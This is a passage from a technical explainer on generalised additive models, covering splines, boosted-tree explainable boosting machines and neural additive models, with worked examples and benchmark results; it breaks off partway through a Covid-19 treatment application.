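# Generalised additive models with learned per-feature modules: boosted trees, pairwise terms and neural additive models

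## What is a generalised additive model?

A generalised additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions of its inputs, one for each input. Statisticians introduced GAMs in the 1980s as a more flexible relative of linear and logistic regression. Since 2012, machine-learning researchers have rebuilt them with decision trees and neural networks, mostly for tabular data, in which each row is a case, such as a patient or loan applicant, and each column is a feature with its own meaning, such as age or income. GAMs are attractive because a person can draw each function as a curve, and the curves together are the complete model. An unrestricted model, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees, can combine all the features in any way and often predicts better, but nobody can draw the whole model as curves.

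### From straight lines to free curves

Linear regression predicts a number, say the price of a house, with the formula

E[y] = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + ... + wK·xK

Here y is the target, the quantity to predict, and x1 to xK are the values of the K features for one case. E[y] is the expected value of y, the average outcome among cases with those feature values. The intercept b is a constant. Each weight w is a slope, so one more unit of x1 adds w1 to the prediction, whether x1 rises from 1 to 2 or from 91 to 92.

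When the outcome is yes or no, its expected value is a probability p, which must lie between 0 and 1, but a sum of straight lines can take any value. Logistic regression therefore sets the sum equal to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5 and can be any real number. Statisticians call a fixed transformation of this kind a link function. Wood (2020) explains in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions* that the link function keeps the predicted mean within its permitted range.

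Both models assume that every feature acts along a straight line, and many features do not. Body temperature is an easy case: too low is dangerous and so is too high, and no single slope can express that. A GAM replaces each product w·x with a function whose shape the training procedure learns from data:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Apart from a Greek letter for the intercept, this is the form in Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*. The symbol g stands for the link function. For a numerical target g usually changes nothing, and for a probability it is the log-odds. The right-hand side is the score. Each f is a shape function, a term from Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, and it takes the value of one feature and returns one number. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases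 in which every shape function is a straight line. (Both papers loosely call the logistic function the link. Strictly, the logistic function turns a score back into a probability, so it is the link's inverse.)

Lou and colleagues illustrated the idea with 10,000 artificial data points whose target was x1 + x2² + √x3 + log(x4) + exp(x5) + 2 sin(x6), plus random noise. Each term involves only one feature, so an additive model can fit everything except the noise, and the six plotted curves come out as a line, a parabola, a square root and so on. They then used 1,030 real samples of concrete to predict compressive strength from eight features describing age and ingredients. Strength rose almost in a straight line with the amount of cement, but its relation to water and to age was strongly curved. A linear model would have fitted these data worse, and its slopes would have misled anyone who read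 them as the effects of water and age.

### One prediction, worked through

Take an invented model of the risk that a patient returns to hospital within a month, with two features: age and the number of earlier admissions. The intercept is −2.0. For a patient of 78 with three earlier admissions, the age curve stands at +0.8 and the admissions curve at +0.4. The score is

−2.0 + 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.8

in log-odds, and the inverse of the link turns it into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31. The intercept alone would have given about 0.12.

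That sum fully explains the prediction. Age contributed twice as much as earlier admissions, both raised the predicted risk, and no other feature contributed. Both contributions come from curves that are the same for every patient. If the age curve is at −0.6 for a patient of 40 who also has three earlier admissions, the admissions curve still contributes +0.4, so the score is −2.2 and the probability is about 0.10. Given the intercept and a plot of both curves over their whole range, a reader can reproduce any of the model's predictions with a ruler and a calculator.

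Agarwal and colleagues give two real accounts of this kind from a model of American credit scores. For a high-scoring applicant, the largest contributions came from a long credit history, 235 months on average, and from using none of the available credit limit. For a low-scoring applicant, they came from having 57 credit agreements and from instalment debts that were still 68% of the original loans. The curve for credit use has a bend that could not be seen from either account alone. Scores mostly fall as people use more of their limit, but below about 10% they rise with use.

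Contributions add up in log-odds, not in probability. In the hospital example, the intercept alone gives a probability of 0.12. Adding the age contribution raises it to 0.23, and adding the +0.4 for earlier admissions then raises it to 0.31, a gain of about eight percentage points. If the same +0.4 is added before age, it raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.17, a gain of only five points. Anyone who wants to tell a patient how many percentage points a feature accounts for therefore has to choose a starting point, because the model doesn't define one.

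### Centring

The equation alone does not determine the height of each curve. If we add 5 to every value of the age curve and subtract 5 from every value of the admissions curve, each patient's total stays the same. More generally, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) state in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that, for any constant Δ, the pair f1 + Δ and f2 − Δ gives the same predictions as f1 and f2. No amount of data can distinguish between the two pairs, but a reader would take the raised age curve to mean that age increases everyone's risk.

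The remedy is centring. For each feature, compute the average m of its shape function over the training data, subtract m from the function, and add it to the intercept:

fk(xk) → fk(xk) − mk,  b → b + m1 + ... + mK

Centring does not change the predictions. Zero on every plot now means the feature's average contribution, so a positive value raises the prediction relative to the average case and a negative value lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues point out that centring also makes the terms modular, because deleting one curve from the model does not shift the average score.

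A centred curve averages zero over the cases, not over the horizontal axis. If nearly all patients are old, the age curve will be near zero among the old and may be far below zero across most of the plot. The intercept is the average score, which for a yes-or-no target is not the same as the average probability. In the hospital example the intercept corresponds to a probability of 0.12, but the mean predicted risk over all patients would normally be somewhat higher, because the logistic function curves upwards at low probabilities. Even after centring, part of an effect can still shift from one curve to another when the features depend on one another.

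### What the sum leaves out

In a GAM, changing one feature has the same effect on the score whatever the values of the other features. Going from one earlier admission to three changes the score by f2(3) − f2(1), whether the patient is 40 or 78. An interaction is a joint effect of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate effects. For example, age and earlier admissions would interact if three admissions were a grave sign in a young patient but an ordinary one in an old patient.

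An invented example shows what an additive model does with such data. Two drugs are harmless separately but together raise a numerical harm score by 2, and the four combinations of taking or not taking each drug are equally common.

| Drugs taken | True score | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 |

The fitted model has an intercept of 0.5 and adds or subtracts 0.5 for each drug, depending on whether it is taken. Its prediction is wrong in all four rows, and its two plots make each drug look mildly harmful on its own, although neither is. More data would not help, because no sum of single-feature functions can fit better.

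Whether two features interact also depends on the scale used for the model's output. The hospital model has no interaction in log-odds, yet the same admissions history raised the probability by eight percentage points from one starting risk and by five from another. In the literature on these models, "interaction" means interaction on the scale of the score unless otherwise specified.

### Two measures of accuracy

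Most comparisons between GAMs and other models use one of two scores.

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is used for numerical targets. It is the square root of the average squared prediction error over all cases. It is in the units of the target, and lower is better. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so errors of 1, 1 and 4 have an average of 2 but an RMSE of about 2.4. The additive fit in the drug example has an RMSE of 0.5.

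For yes-or-no targets, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two patients who returned to hospital have predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who did not have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The model orders five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing a GAM's intercept doesn't affect it, and a model can have an excellent AUC even if all its probabilities are too high.

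In the neural additive model paper, Agarwal and colleagues describe the AUC in their main comparison as the area under the precision-recall curve, a different measure that suits rare outcomes, but a later table gives ROC AUC. The main figures are probably ROC AUC too, because plain logistic regression gets 0.975 on a dataset with 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions. That score is believable for ROC AUC but would be astonishing for the area under the precision-recall curve.

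### Where the models came from

Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the name and the general method in *Generalized Additive Models*. They combined generalised linear models with the good smoothers statisticians already had. Generalised linear models, then 14 years old, put linear regression, logistic regression and several related models into one framework with a link function. Smoothers draw a curve through a scatter of points without assuming a formula for it.

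Hastie and Tibshirani had a practical reason for smoothing one feature at a time. A smoother estimates the outcome at a point by averaging over nearby cases, and in many dimensions hardly any cases are nearby. Suppose the data are spread evenly and a neighbourhood covers a tenth of each feature's range. It then contains a tenth of the cases with one feature, but only a thousandth with three. Hastie and Tibshirani's example had 306 patients, so a three-dimensional neighbourhood of that size would hold less than one patient on average. A sum of one-dimensional curves avoids this problem but introduces error wherever the true relationship is not additive.

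To fit all the curves they used backfitting, which they credit to work by Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle in 1981. For a numerical target it goes like this:

1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every shape function to zero.
2. Pick one feature. From each outcome subtract the intercept and the current values of all the other shape functions. What remains is the part that the others leave unexplained.
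3. Smooth this remainder against the chosen feature. The resulting curve replaces that feature's old shape function.
4. Do the same for the next feature, and keep cycling through them all until the total squared error stops falling.

If the smoother in step 3 fits only straight lines, the procedure gives the same result as ordinary linear regression. Yes-or-no targets require an outer loop, since the log-odds of an observed 0 or 1 are infinite. Each round computes an adjusted outcome for each case by adding (y − p) / (p(1 − p)) to the current score, where p is the current predicted probability. It then runs backfitting on these outcomes, with weight p(1 − p) for each case. Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani (1989), in *Linear Smoothers and Additive Models*, later showed that backfitting is a form of the Gauss-Seidel method, which solves a system of linear equations one unknown at a time, and proved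 that it converges for a class of smoothers that includes cubic splines.

The 306 patients had undergone surgery for breast cancer at a Chicago hospital, and the target was five-year survival. The features were age, year of operation and number of cancerous lymph nodes. Hastie and Tibshirani measured fit by deviance, the counterpart of squared error for probabilities. Fitting a straight line to each feature reduced the deviance by 7% compared with a model with no features, and fitting free curves reduced it by 13%. Other statisticians had already analysed the data by hand, and their formula, which had a cubic in age, a logarithm of the node count and a product of age and year, reduced it by 15%. The automatic method therefore achieved most of the experts' reduction, and its curves looked much like their terms, but it could not express the product, which is an interaction.

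The 1986 paper used a simpler smoother than splines, fitting a short straight line around each point, though short accounts of this history often say that the first GAMs used splines. It named cubic splines as an interesting alternative, and they later became the usual choice. A spline is a chain of polynomial pieces joined smoothly, and the fitting procedure adds a penalty for curvature, the integral of the squared second derivative. A heavy penalty flattens the curve into a straight line, while a light one lets it follow the data closely. Later methods estimate the penalty's weight as part of the fitting. Smoothness is still part of the statistical definition. *Generalized Additive Models* (Wood, 2024) defines the class by its sum of smooth functions.

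The machine-learning versions keep the sum but don't require the shape functions to be smooth. In 2012 Lou and colleagues built shape functions out of small decision trees and found that they predicted better than splines. In 2013 Lou, Caruana and colleagues added functions of a few selected pairs of features and called the result GA2M (*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*). The neural additive model (NAM) of Agarwal and colleagues (first version 2020, published 2021) uses a separate neural network for each shape function and trains the networks together.

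## How are the feature curves learned with boosted trees?

Boosted-tree GAMs build each curve from many very small decision trees, each using only one feature. A single tree is crude, but adding up hundreds or thousands of them makes the model accurate, because each tree corrects a little of the error left by the earlier ones.

### A tree on one feature

A regression tree uses yes-or-no tests to sort cases into final groups, called leaves, and predicts the leaf's average outcome for every case in it. If every test uses the same feature, each leaf covers an interval of that feature, and the plot of the tree's predictions is a step function, with one step for two leaves and three steps for four.

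Suppose four patients aged 20, 30, 60 and 70 stay in hospital for 1, 2, 6 and 7 days. A two-leaf tree can split them at any of the three gaps between their ages. With the threshold between 30 and 60, the leaves predict 1.5 and 6.5 days, and the squared errors add up to 1. Either of the other thresholds gives a total of 14. The training procedure tries all three thresholds and keeps the one with the smallest total.

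A two-leaf tree has only one step, but any staircase-shaped curve is a sum of such trees, one for each step, plus a constant. Small trees can therefore produce complicated curves if there are enough of them.

Two common ways to combine trees are bagging and gradient boosting. Bagging draws many random samples from the training data, fits a tree to each and averages their predictions. The thresholds differ slightly between trees, so the average has many small steps instead of a few large ones and depends less on any single case. Gradient boosting fits trees in sequence, each to the residuals, or remaining errors, of the trees before it. For a numerical target, the residual is the outcome minus the prediction. For a yes-or-no target, it is y − p, where y is the outcome coded as 0 or 1 and p is the predicted probability of a 1. Each leaf then changes the predicted log-odds by the sum of its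 residuals divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the cases in that leaf.

An ordinary boosted tree can test several features, so it can learn interactions, such as one between age and earlier admissions. To get a GAM, Lou and colleagues restricted each tree to one feature and cycled through the features in order. The procedure resembles backfitting, except that it adds each new fit to the feature's old function instead of replacing that function.

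### The 2012 comparison

Lou and colleagues compared splines with four kinds of tree-based shape function: single trees, bagged trees, boosted trees, and boosted bagged trees, which use a bagged set of 100 trees at every boosting step. They fitted splines by penalised least squares, the standard method, and also fitted both splines and trees by backfitting and by gradient boosting. They used 12 datasets, half with numerical targets and half with yes-or-no targets, which had between 1,030 and 50,000 cases and at most about 90 features.

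The figures below are test errors, each divided by the error of penalised splines on the same dataset and then averaged. They leave out the artificial dataset with the six known curves.

| Model | Numerical targets (RMSE) | Yes-or-no targets (error rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Penalised splines | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Boosted single trees, 2 leaves | 0.98 | 0.97 |
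| Boosted single trees, 16 leaves | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| Boosted bagged trees, 3 leaves | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Boosted bagged trees, 16 leaves | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| Boosted bagged trees, leaves chosen on validation data | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Random forest (unrestricted) | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over linear regression came from fitting curves of any kind instead of straight lines. (The paper's text says that splines had 60% lower RMSE than linear regression, but the averages of 1.00 and 1.68 give a reduction of about 40%.) Nearly all of this average reduction came from two datasets. RMSE fell from 9.72 to 2.81 on data about the state of multi-user computers and from 10.43 to 5.67 on the concrete data, but by 4% or less on the other three.

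The best trees improved on splines by a further 5 or 6% on average, and this gain was also uneven. The error rate fell from 6.43% to 4.78% on a spam-filtering dataset, and RMSE fell from 5.67 to 4.89 on the concrete dataset and from 2.81 to 2.59 on the computer dataset. On the other eight datasets the two methods were within 4% of each other, and splines were slightly better on one of these, a music dataset. On a new dataset, the difference between splines and trees will therefore probably be small, though trees will occasionally be much better.

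### Why small bagged trees won

Lou and colleagues explained the ranking by splitting the error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions of many models, each trained on a different sample. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. For each numerical dataset, they set aside 20% of the cases for testing, drew ten training samples from the rest, and ran every method on all ten.

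Splines had very low variance but sometimes high bias. Trees with two to four leaves had lower bias, and their variance stayed low enough that their total error was lower. With larger trees, variance rose sharply. On the computer data, the RMSE of boosted single trees rose from 2.68 with two leaves to 7.07 with 16. Bagging inside each boosting step reduced the 16-leaf RMSE to 4.16, still well above the two-leaf result.

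Large trees had no compensating advantage, because two-leaf trees can add up to the same staircases. A 16-leaf tree fits up to 16 groups at once, and some may be so small that their average is mostly noise. A two-leaf tree fits only the strongest remaining step, so boosting can stop before it starts fitting noise.

Backfitting did about as well as boosting on numerical targets when it used bagged trees. On yes-or-no targets it was unstable, and some runs diverged or never finished. It was also the slowest method, because it discards its earlier work in every round. Its worst combination, with boosted 16-leaf trees, had an average RMSE of 1.79 on the table's scale, worse than straight lines. Lou and colleagues recommended gradient boosting with bagged trees, using a validation set to choose the number of leaves, which was usually two, three or four.

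### The explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the descendant of this method that most people now use. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced it as part of an open-source software package of the same name, and Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting*, set out the training procedure in detail. In outline it runs as follows, with the current default settings from InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* page:

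1. Divide each numerical feature into at most 1,024 bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. For a feature such as occupation, each category is a bin. Missing values get a bin of their own.
2. Set the intercept, set every feature's function to zero in all its bins, and compute the residuals.
3. Fit a tree to the residuals using the first feature alone. It has two leaves, with at least four cases in each, and its threshold must lie between two bins.
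4. Multiply the tree's predictions by the learning rate, which is 0.04 for numerical targets and 0.015 for yes-or-no targets. Add the result to the feature's function, bin by bin.
5. Update the residuals and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next feature. A pass through all the features is one round.
6. Keep going until 100 rounds bring no improvement on a validation set, which is 15% of the data, or until the limit of 50,000 rounds.

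Binning is mainly for speed, since the search for a threshold only has to consider the edges of the bins. The exact threshold is not very important. Nori and colleagues also built a version that protects the privacy of the people in the data and picks thresholds at random, and they found that the random thresholds reduced accuracy only slightly.

Step 4 makes the finished model compact. Each tree adds one constant to some bins and another constant to the rest, so the program can add these constants to a table with one number per bin and then discard the tree. However many trees training produces, a numerical feature ends up with a table of at most about a thousand numbers, and plotting this table gives the feature's curve. To compute a score, the program looks up one number per feature and adds them to the intercept.

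An EBM learns a table for every feature, including useless ones. Greenwell's *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package* contrasts this with ordinary boosting, which can ignore an irrelevant feature. An EBM with 300 features has at least 300 terms, and usually more, because the package also adds functions of selected pairs of features by default.

### Two updates by hand

In a small example, the features x1 and x2 can each be 0 or 1, which gives four cases, and the target is y = 2·x1 + x2. The intercept is the average outcome, 1.5. The learning rate is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic short.

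| x1 | x2 | y | Residual at start | After feature 1 | After feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The first tree separates the cases with x1 = 0 from those with x1 = 1. The average residuals in its leaves are −1 and +1. Boosting adds half of each average to the function for feature 1, which becomes −0.5 at x1 = 0 and +0.5 at x1 = 1. Subtracting these values from the residuals gives the fifth column.

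The second tree splits on x2. The cases with x2 = 0 now have residuals of −1.0 and 0.0, which average −0.5, and the residuals for x2 = 1 average +0.5. Half of each average is again added to the model, so the function for feature 2 becomes −0.25 at 0 and +0.25 at 1.

Every residual is now half its starting value, and each further round halves it again. After r rounds, the function for feature 1 has the values ±(1 − 0.5^r), and the function for feature 2 has half those values. They approach ±1 for feature 1 and ±0.5 for feature 2. At these limits, the gap between the two values is 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, matching the multipliers in the formula for y. With the default learning rate of 0.04, each round would remove only 4% of the remaining error, and the functions would need 113 rounds to come within 1% of these limits.

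A low learning rate, η, keeps the order of the features from mattering much. Suppose the two features were exact copies of each other. In each round, the first would fit a fraction η of the error remaining at the start of the round and the second would fit η(1 − η), so the first would end up with 1/(2 − η) of the total effect. That share is 100% at a learning rate of 1, two thirds at 0.5 and 51% at 0.04. A low rate therefore splits the effect almost evenly between identical features, although many other splits would give the same predictions.

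### What the package does now

InterpretML version 0.5.1, released in February 2024, made two changes to the default training procedure, according to the *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* page. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page still describes the training as a cycle through the features, as most research papers do.

The first change is smoothing, in which training starts with heavily restrained rounds that set the basic shape of each curve, currently 75 for yes-or-no targets and 500 for numerical ones. The second is greedy boosting, in which the next tree goes to the feature that is expected to reduce error the most instead of the next in line. By default, there are ten greedy steps for each cyclic one. The share of cycles meant to improve the model also now defaults to zero, so the cycles only update the estimates of how useful each feature is.

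The result is still a GAM, since each tree uses one feature. But according to InterpretML, the curves may differ from those of the older procedure, which users can approximate by setting the greedy ratio to 0. In *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026) distinguish the EBM from component-wise boosting, an older method, because component-wise boosting picks the best feature at each step and the EBM does not. Much of that distinction disappears with the current defaults.

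Other defaults have also changed. InterpretML's *Releases* page records that the limit on rounds rose from 5,000 to 25,000 in March 2024, and it has since doubled to 50,000. Two papers that report results for a "default EBM" may therefore have used noticeably different training procedures.

Krúpová and colleagues also point out that the package stops training all the curves at the same time, so one feature's curve may start to fit noise while another is still improving. They add that the existing proof of convergence on the training data applies only to boosting without bagging and doesn't establish that the limit is unique. There is no comparable proof for the bagged version.

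### Bags and error bars

*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes two levels of bagging that EBMs can use. Inner bagging, which performed best in the 2012 comparison, fits trees to several random subsets of the cases at every step and averages them. Outer bagging repeats the entire training on different random subsets and averages the finished curves.

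Inner bagging is now off by default. InterpretML recommends either 0 or 20 inner bags, and warns that using 20 typically makes training take about 20 times as long. Outer bagging is still on by default, with 14 bags that each use a different validation set. Averaging the 14 step-shaped curves makes the final curve smoother. It also makes some overfitting within each bag tolerable, because errors that differ between bags partly cancel.

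The outer bags also supply the error bars on EBM plots. Each bin has 14 values, one from each bag, and the bar shows their standard deviation. A wide bar means that the curve's height there depends heavily on which cases happened to be in the training data. This is common where there are few cases.

These bars can understate the uncertainty in a curve, because each default bag trains on 85% of the data and any two bags share most of their cases. A curve's height in a bin is a kind of average, and a plain average varies only about 0.4 times as much across random 85% subsamples as it would across entirely new datasets of the full size. The bars also don't reflect errors that all the bags share.

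Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough version of the idea in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. They generated 1,000 cases from known additive functions, trained EBMs on 250 random resamples, and computed intervals that should have contained the model's true output 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 29% of the time with five features and 51% with 20.

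Their alternative adds each new tree to a running average instead of a sum, which makes it possible to derive mathematically how the curves vary from dataset to dataset. One version achieved coverage of about 95% in the same tests, but its intervals were five to seven times as wide and its estimates were less accurate. Its RMSE was 0.66 against 0.51 for the resampled EBMs with five features, and 1.00 against 0.58 with 20. The ordinary EBM's error bars greatly understated the uncertainty, however, so they are best read as a minimum until the package offers something better.

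### Steps or smooth curves

A spline's curvature penalty turns a sudden jump into a ramp that begins before the true threshold and ends after it. A tree can fit the jump with a single split.

The ability to fit jumps matters more when the real relationships contain them, and Lou and colleagues argue that they often do. Water freezes and boils at definite temperatures, and people use cut-offs when they grant loans, admit students or choose medical treatments. The effects of such treatment decisions then appear in medical data. Bosschieter and colleagues trained an EBM on 153,432 births to predict preterm pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The curve for the mother's body mass index was smooth and nearly straight in some ranges but had large jumps in others, which they presume reflect clinical interventions. A spline would probably have blurred these jumps,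 which a doctor would most want to examine.

Trees are also safer than splines where data are sparse. On the spam data, several spline curves climbed or fell steeply at high word frequencies, where there were hardly any messages. A tree's curve is flat beyond its last threshold. Both methods have little evidence in that range, but a flat line does less damage than a steep extrapolation.

The drawback of boosted trees is that their feature curves are jagged. A smooth trend appears as a staircase, and some of the steps come from noise in the sample. Two trees with neighbouring thresholds and opposite effects leave a spike between the thresholds, and a few unusual cases can be enough to produce one. A spurious step looks just like a real threshold on the plot, so a reader may invent a cause for it. Lou and colleagues conceded that spline plots are more pleasing to the eye and may seem easier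 to interpret, but objected that the smoother curves missed structure and, on these two datasets, predicted worse.

When the true curves are smooth, the choice of tree settings matters more. On the artificial data with six smooth curves, splines had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.11 for boosted two-leaf trees without bagging. Bagged three-leaf trees had an error of 0.03, so well-chosen trees did at least as well as splines even on smooth curves, which suit splines. The current package, InterpretML, suggests two leaves for smooth features and three for data with categories or many sharp transitions.

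Users can also require more evidence for each step in a curve. In most of their models, Bosschieter and colleagues required at least 25 cases per leaf and used 25 inner and 25 outer bags, far above the current defaults. They then trained EBMs on subsets of increasing size and measured how much each curve differed from the one trained on all the data. The curves stabilised quickly as the number of cases grew. A jump that stays in the same place across these subsets is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, though it may still reflect how doctors treated the patients rather than the patients' biology.

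## How do neural additive models learn the curves?

A neural additive model (NAM) has the same form as a boosted-tree GAM, but each shape function is a small neural network instead of a sum of trees. Boosting builds the curves one tree at a time, whereas a NAM starts with a random curve for every feature and adjusts all of them together. Agarwal and colleagues found NAMs about as accurate as EBMs, so the main reason to use networks is what people can build with them.

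### One network per feature

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed function. The usual function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With one input, a ReLU unit's output is flat on one side of some point and a sloped straight line on the other, so a layer of these units can form a curve out of straight segments.

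Agarwal and colleagues tried two designs for the feature networks. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, which comes to 6,401 weights and constants per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units designed for curves with sudden jumps. The model is additive because the networks for different features are not connected to each other.

The size of the networks does not make the finished model harder to read, because each network still amounts to one curve.

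William Potts had proposed a similar model, the generalised additive neural network, in 1999. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, each feature's network began with one hidden unit. A person then inspected plots of the remaining errors, decided whether to add or remove units, and retrained the model. This was so laborious that the networks typically had only one to five hidden units. Potts did not train them with backpropagation, the standard method today.

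### Training all the curves together

A NAM learns by gradient descent. Each training step computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation efficiently computes all these rates of change in one backward pass through the network.

For a yes-or-no target, the error on one case is the cross-entropy, −y·log(p) − (1 − y)·log(1 − p). Its rate of change with respect to the score is p − y, the negative of the residual used in boosting. Because the score is a plain sum, every feature network receives this same number.

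The invented patient, aged 78 with three earlier admissions, had a predicted risk of returning to hospital of 0.31. If the patient returns, the residual is 0.69. A single training step then raises both the age network's output at 78 and the admissions network's output at 3, whereas a one-feature tree would change only one of the two curves. The age curve will usually rise at 77 and 79 too, because the same weights determine the output at neighbouring ages.

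In practice each step averages over a batch of 1,024 cases. Agarwal and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 passes through the data and stopped earlier if the error on a validation set no longer improved.

With thousands of weights per feature, the curves can easily fit noise. The quantity that training minimises therefore includes two penalties:

average of [error + λ1 · (f1(x1)² + ... + fK(xK)²) / K] + λ2 · (size of the weights)

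The output penalty, with strength λ1, pulls every curve towards zero unless the data support a contribution. Weight decay, with strength λ2, keeps the weights small. Training also uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step so that no curve relies heavily on a few of them. Feature dropout switches off whole feature networks in the same way. It is meant to spread an effect across correlated features, since the model may otherwise assign all of it to one. After tuning, the best feature dropout rate was zero on four of five datasets and 0.05 on the fifth, so the published models barely used it.

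For each test, Agarwal and colleagues combined 20 NAMs trained on different random splits between training and validation data. Averaging the scores of several NAMs is the same as averaging their curves feature by feature, so the ensemble is still a GAM. They plotted each member's curve as a thin line. The spread of the lines indicates the uncertainty but, like the error bars of an EBM, is best read as a minimum.

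### A unit for sudden jumps

Networks of ordinary units tend to learn smooth curves, while medical and other real data often contain jumps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore designed the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Training determines w and b, and f is a ReLU with a cap, here at 1. The output is 0 until x reaches b, then rises linearly to 1 and stays there. With w = 4 the slope is e⁴, or about 55, so the rise spans about 0.018 units of x. If ages from 18 to 90 are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, that is about eight months. Such a unit is almost a step function, much like a two-leaf tree.

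An ordinary unit could have a weight of 55 too, but networks normally start with small weights and change them gradually. In an ExU, moving w from 3 to 4 raises the slope from 20 to 55. The unit therefore makes steep curves easier to learn, without enlarging the set of curves that a network can represent. ExUs with standard starting weights also failed to learn jagged curves, so Agarwal and colleagues started w at around 3 to 4. The curves are then jagged from the outset, and strong regularisation has to smooth them.

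The experiment behind the design used 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1. For each input, Agarwal and colleagues drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and generated 100 yes-or-no labels with that probability, so the correct curve jumps at random from one input to the next. After 10,000 passes through the data, a network of 1,024 ordinary ReLU units and a network with three hidden layers had each learned a fairly smooth curve. A network of 1,024 ExUs followed the jumps much more closely.

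This is weak evidence that ExUs improve real models. The jumps were random by construction, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of the ability to overfit. The ExU network also differed from the ordinary one in its cap and its jagged start, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the exponential. The ordinary networks no longer failed when each training step used all the data instead of a batch.

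The task on MIMIC-II, a collection of intensive-care records, is to predict which patients die. NAMs with ExUs learned jumpier curves than NAMs with ordinary units, but both had an AUC of about 0.829, so accuracy was no reason to prefer either set of curves. On the card-fraud data, ExUs did better, with an AUC of 0.980 against 0.974. On the other three datasets, tuning selected ordinary units.

In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) repeated part of the comparison and found that the result depended on whether the models were ensembled. On MIMIC-II, a single NAM scored 0.824 with ExUs and 0.827 with ordinary units, while ensembles scored 0.830 and 0.829. ExU curves vary more between training runs, so they gain more from averaging. Chang and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of unit are probably similarly accurate.

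Zhang and colleagues write in their review of additive models that follow-up research suggests ordinary ReLU units perform better in practice. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022) tried both designs in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* and found that the three-layer ReLU network was the best NAM in most of their experiments. ReLU is the more sensible default, especially for anyone who wants to train one model instead of 20.

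### Learning several targets at once

A NAM is differentiable, so we can use calculus to work out how a small change in any weight affects the output. Gradient descent can therefore train it as one part of a larger differentiable system. An ordinary tree is harder to include, because a small change in a threshold either has no effect or moves some cases abruptly to a different leaf.

Agarwal and colleagues first used this property for multitask learning, in which one model learns several related targets. Each feature gets several small networks, or subnets, instead of one, and each target mixes their outputs with its own weights:

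fk,t(x) = a1 · n1(x) + a2 · n2(x) + ... + aS · nS(x)

Here n1 to nS are the subnets of feature k, and the weights a are specific to feature k and target t. Targets can share a subnet where their curves are similar and use different subnets where they differ. A reader can ignore the subnets, because the mixture is still a single curve for each feature and target.

They tested the design on artificial data with three features and six targets. The first two features had the same functions for every target, while the third had a different combination of a sine wave and a cosine wave for each. With 2,500 training cases, the multitask NAM's mean squared error averaged 0.712, compared with 1.083 for NAMs trained on one target at a time. The multitask NAM did better in 119 of 120 comparisons (six targets in each of 20 repetitions). Extra subnets helped the single-target models only marginally.

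The improvement is larger than those two averages suggest. Agarwal and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 5/6 to the targets, so even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.694. The multitask NAM's error was 0.018 above this level and the single-target NAMs' error was 0.389 above it, so sharing removed about 95% of the avoidable error.

But the test strongly favoured sharing, since the targets shared two of their three curves and the noise was heavy. Real data have shown much smaller gains. On criminal records, with reoffending by men and by women as separate targets, AUC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739. Radenovic and colleagues gave each feature five subnets instead of one in a NAM that distinguishes seven types of forest cover. Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.2%, with five times as many parameters.

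### A model of Covid-19 treatments

In the second application, the NAM does not predict the outcome directly. It produces the parameters of another model. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know which Covid-19 patients benefit from which drugs. In simplified form, a model of the risk of death could be

log-odds of death = a + β1·t1 + β2·t2 + ...

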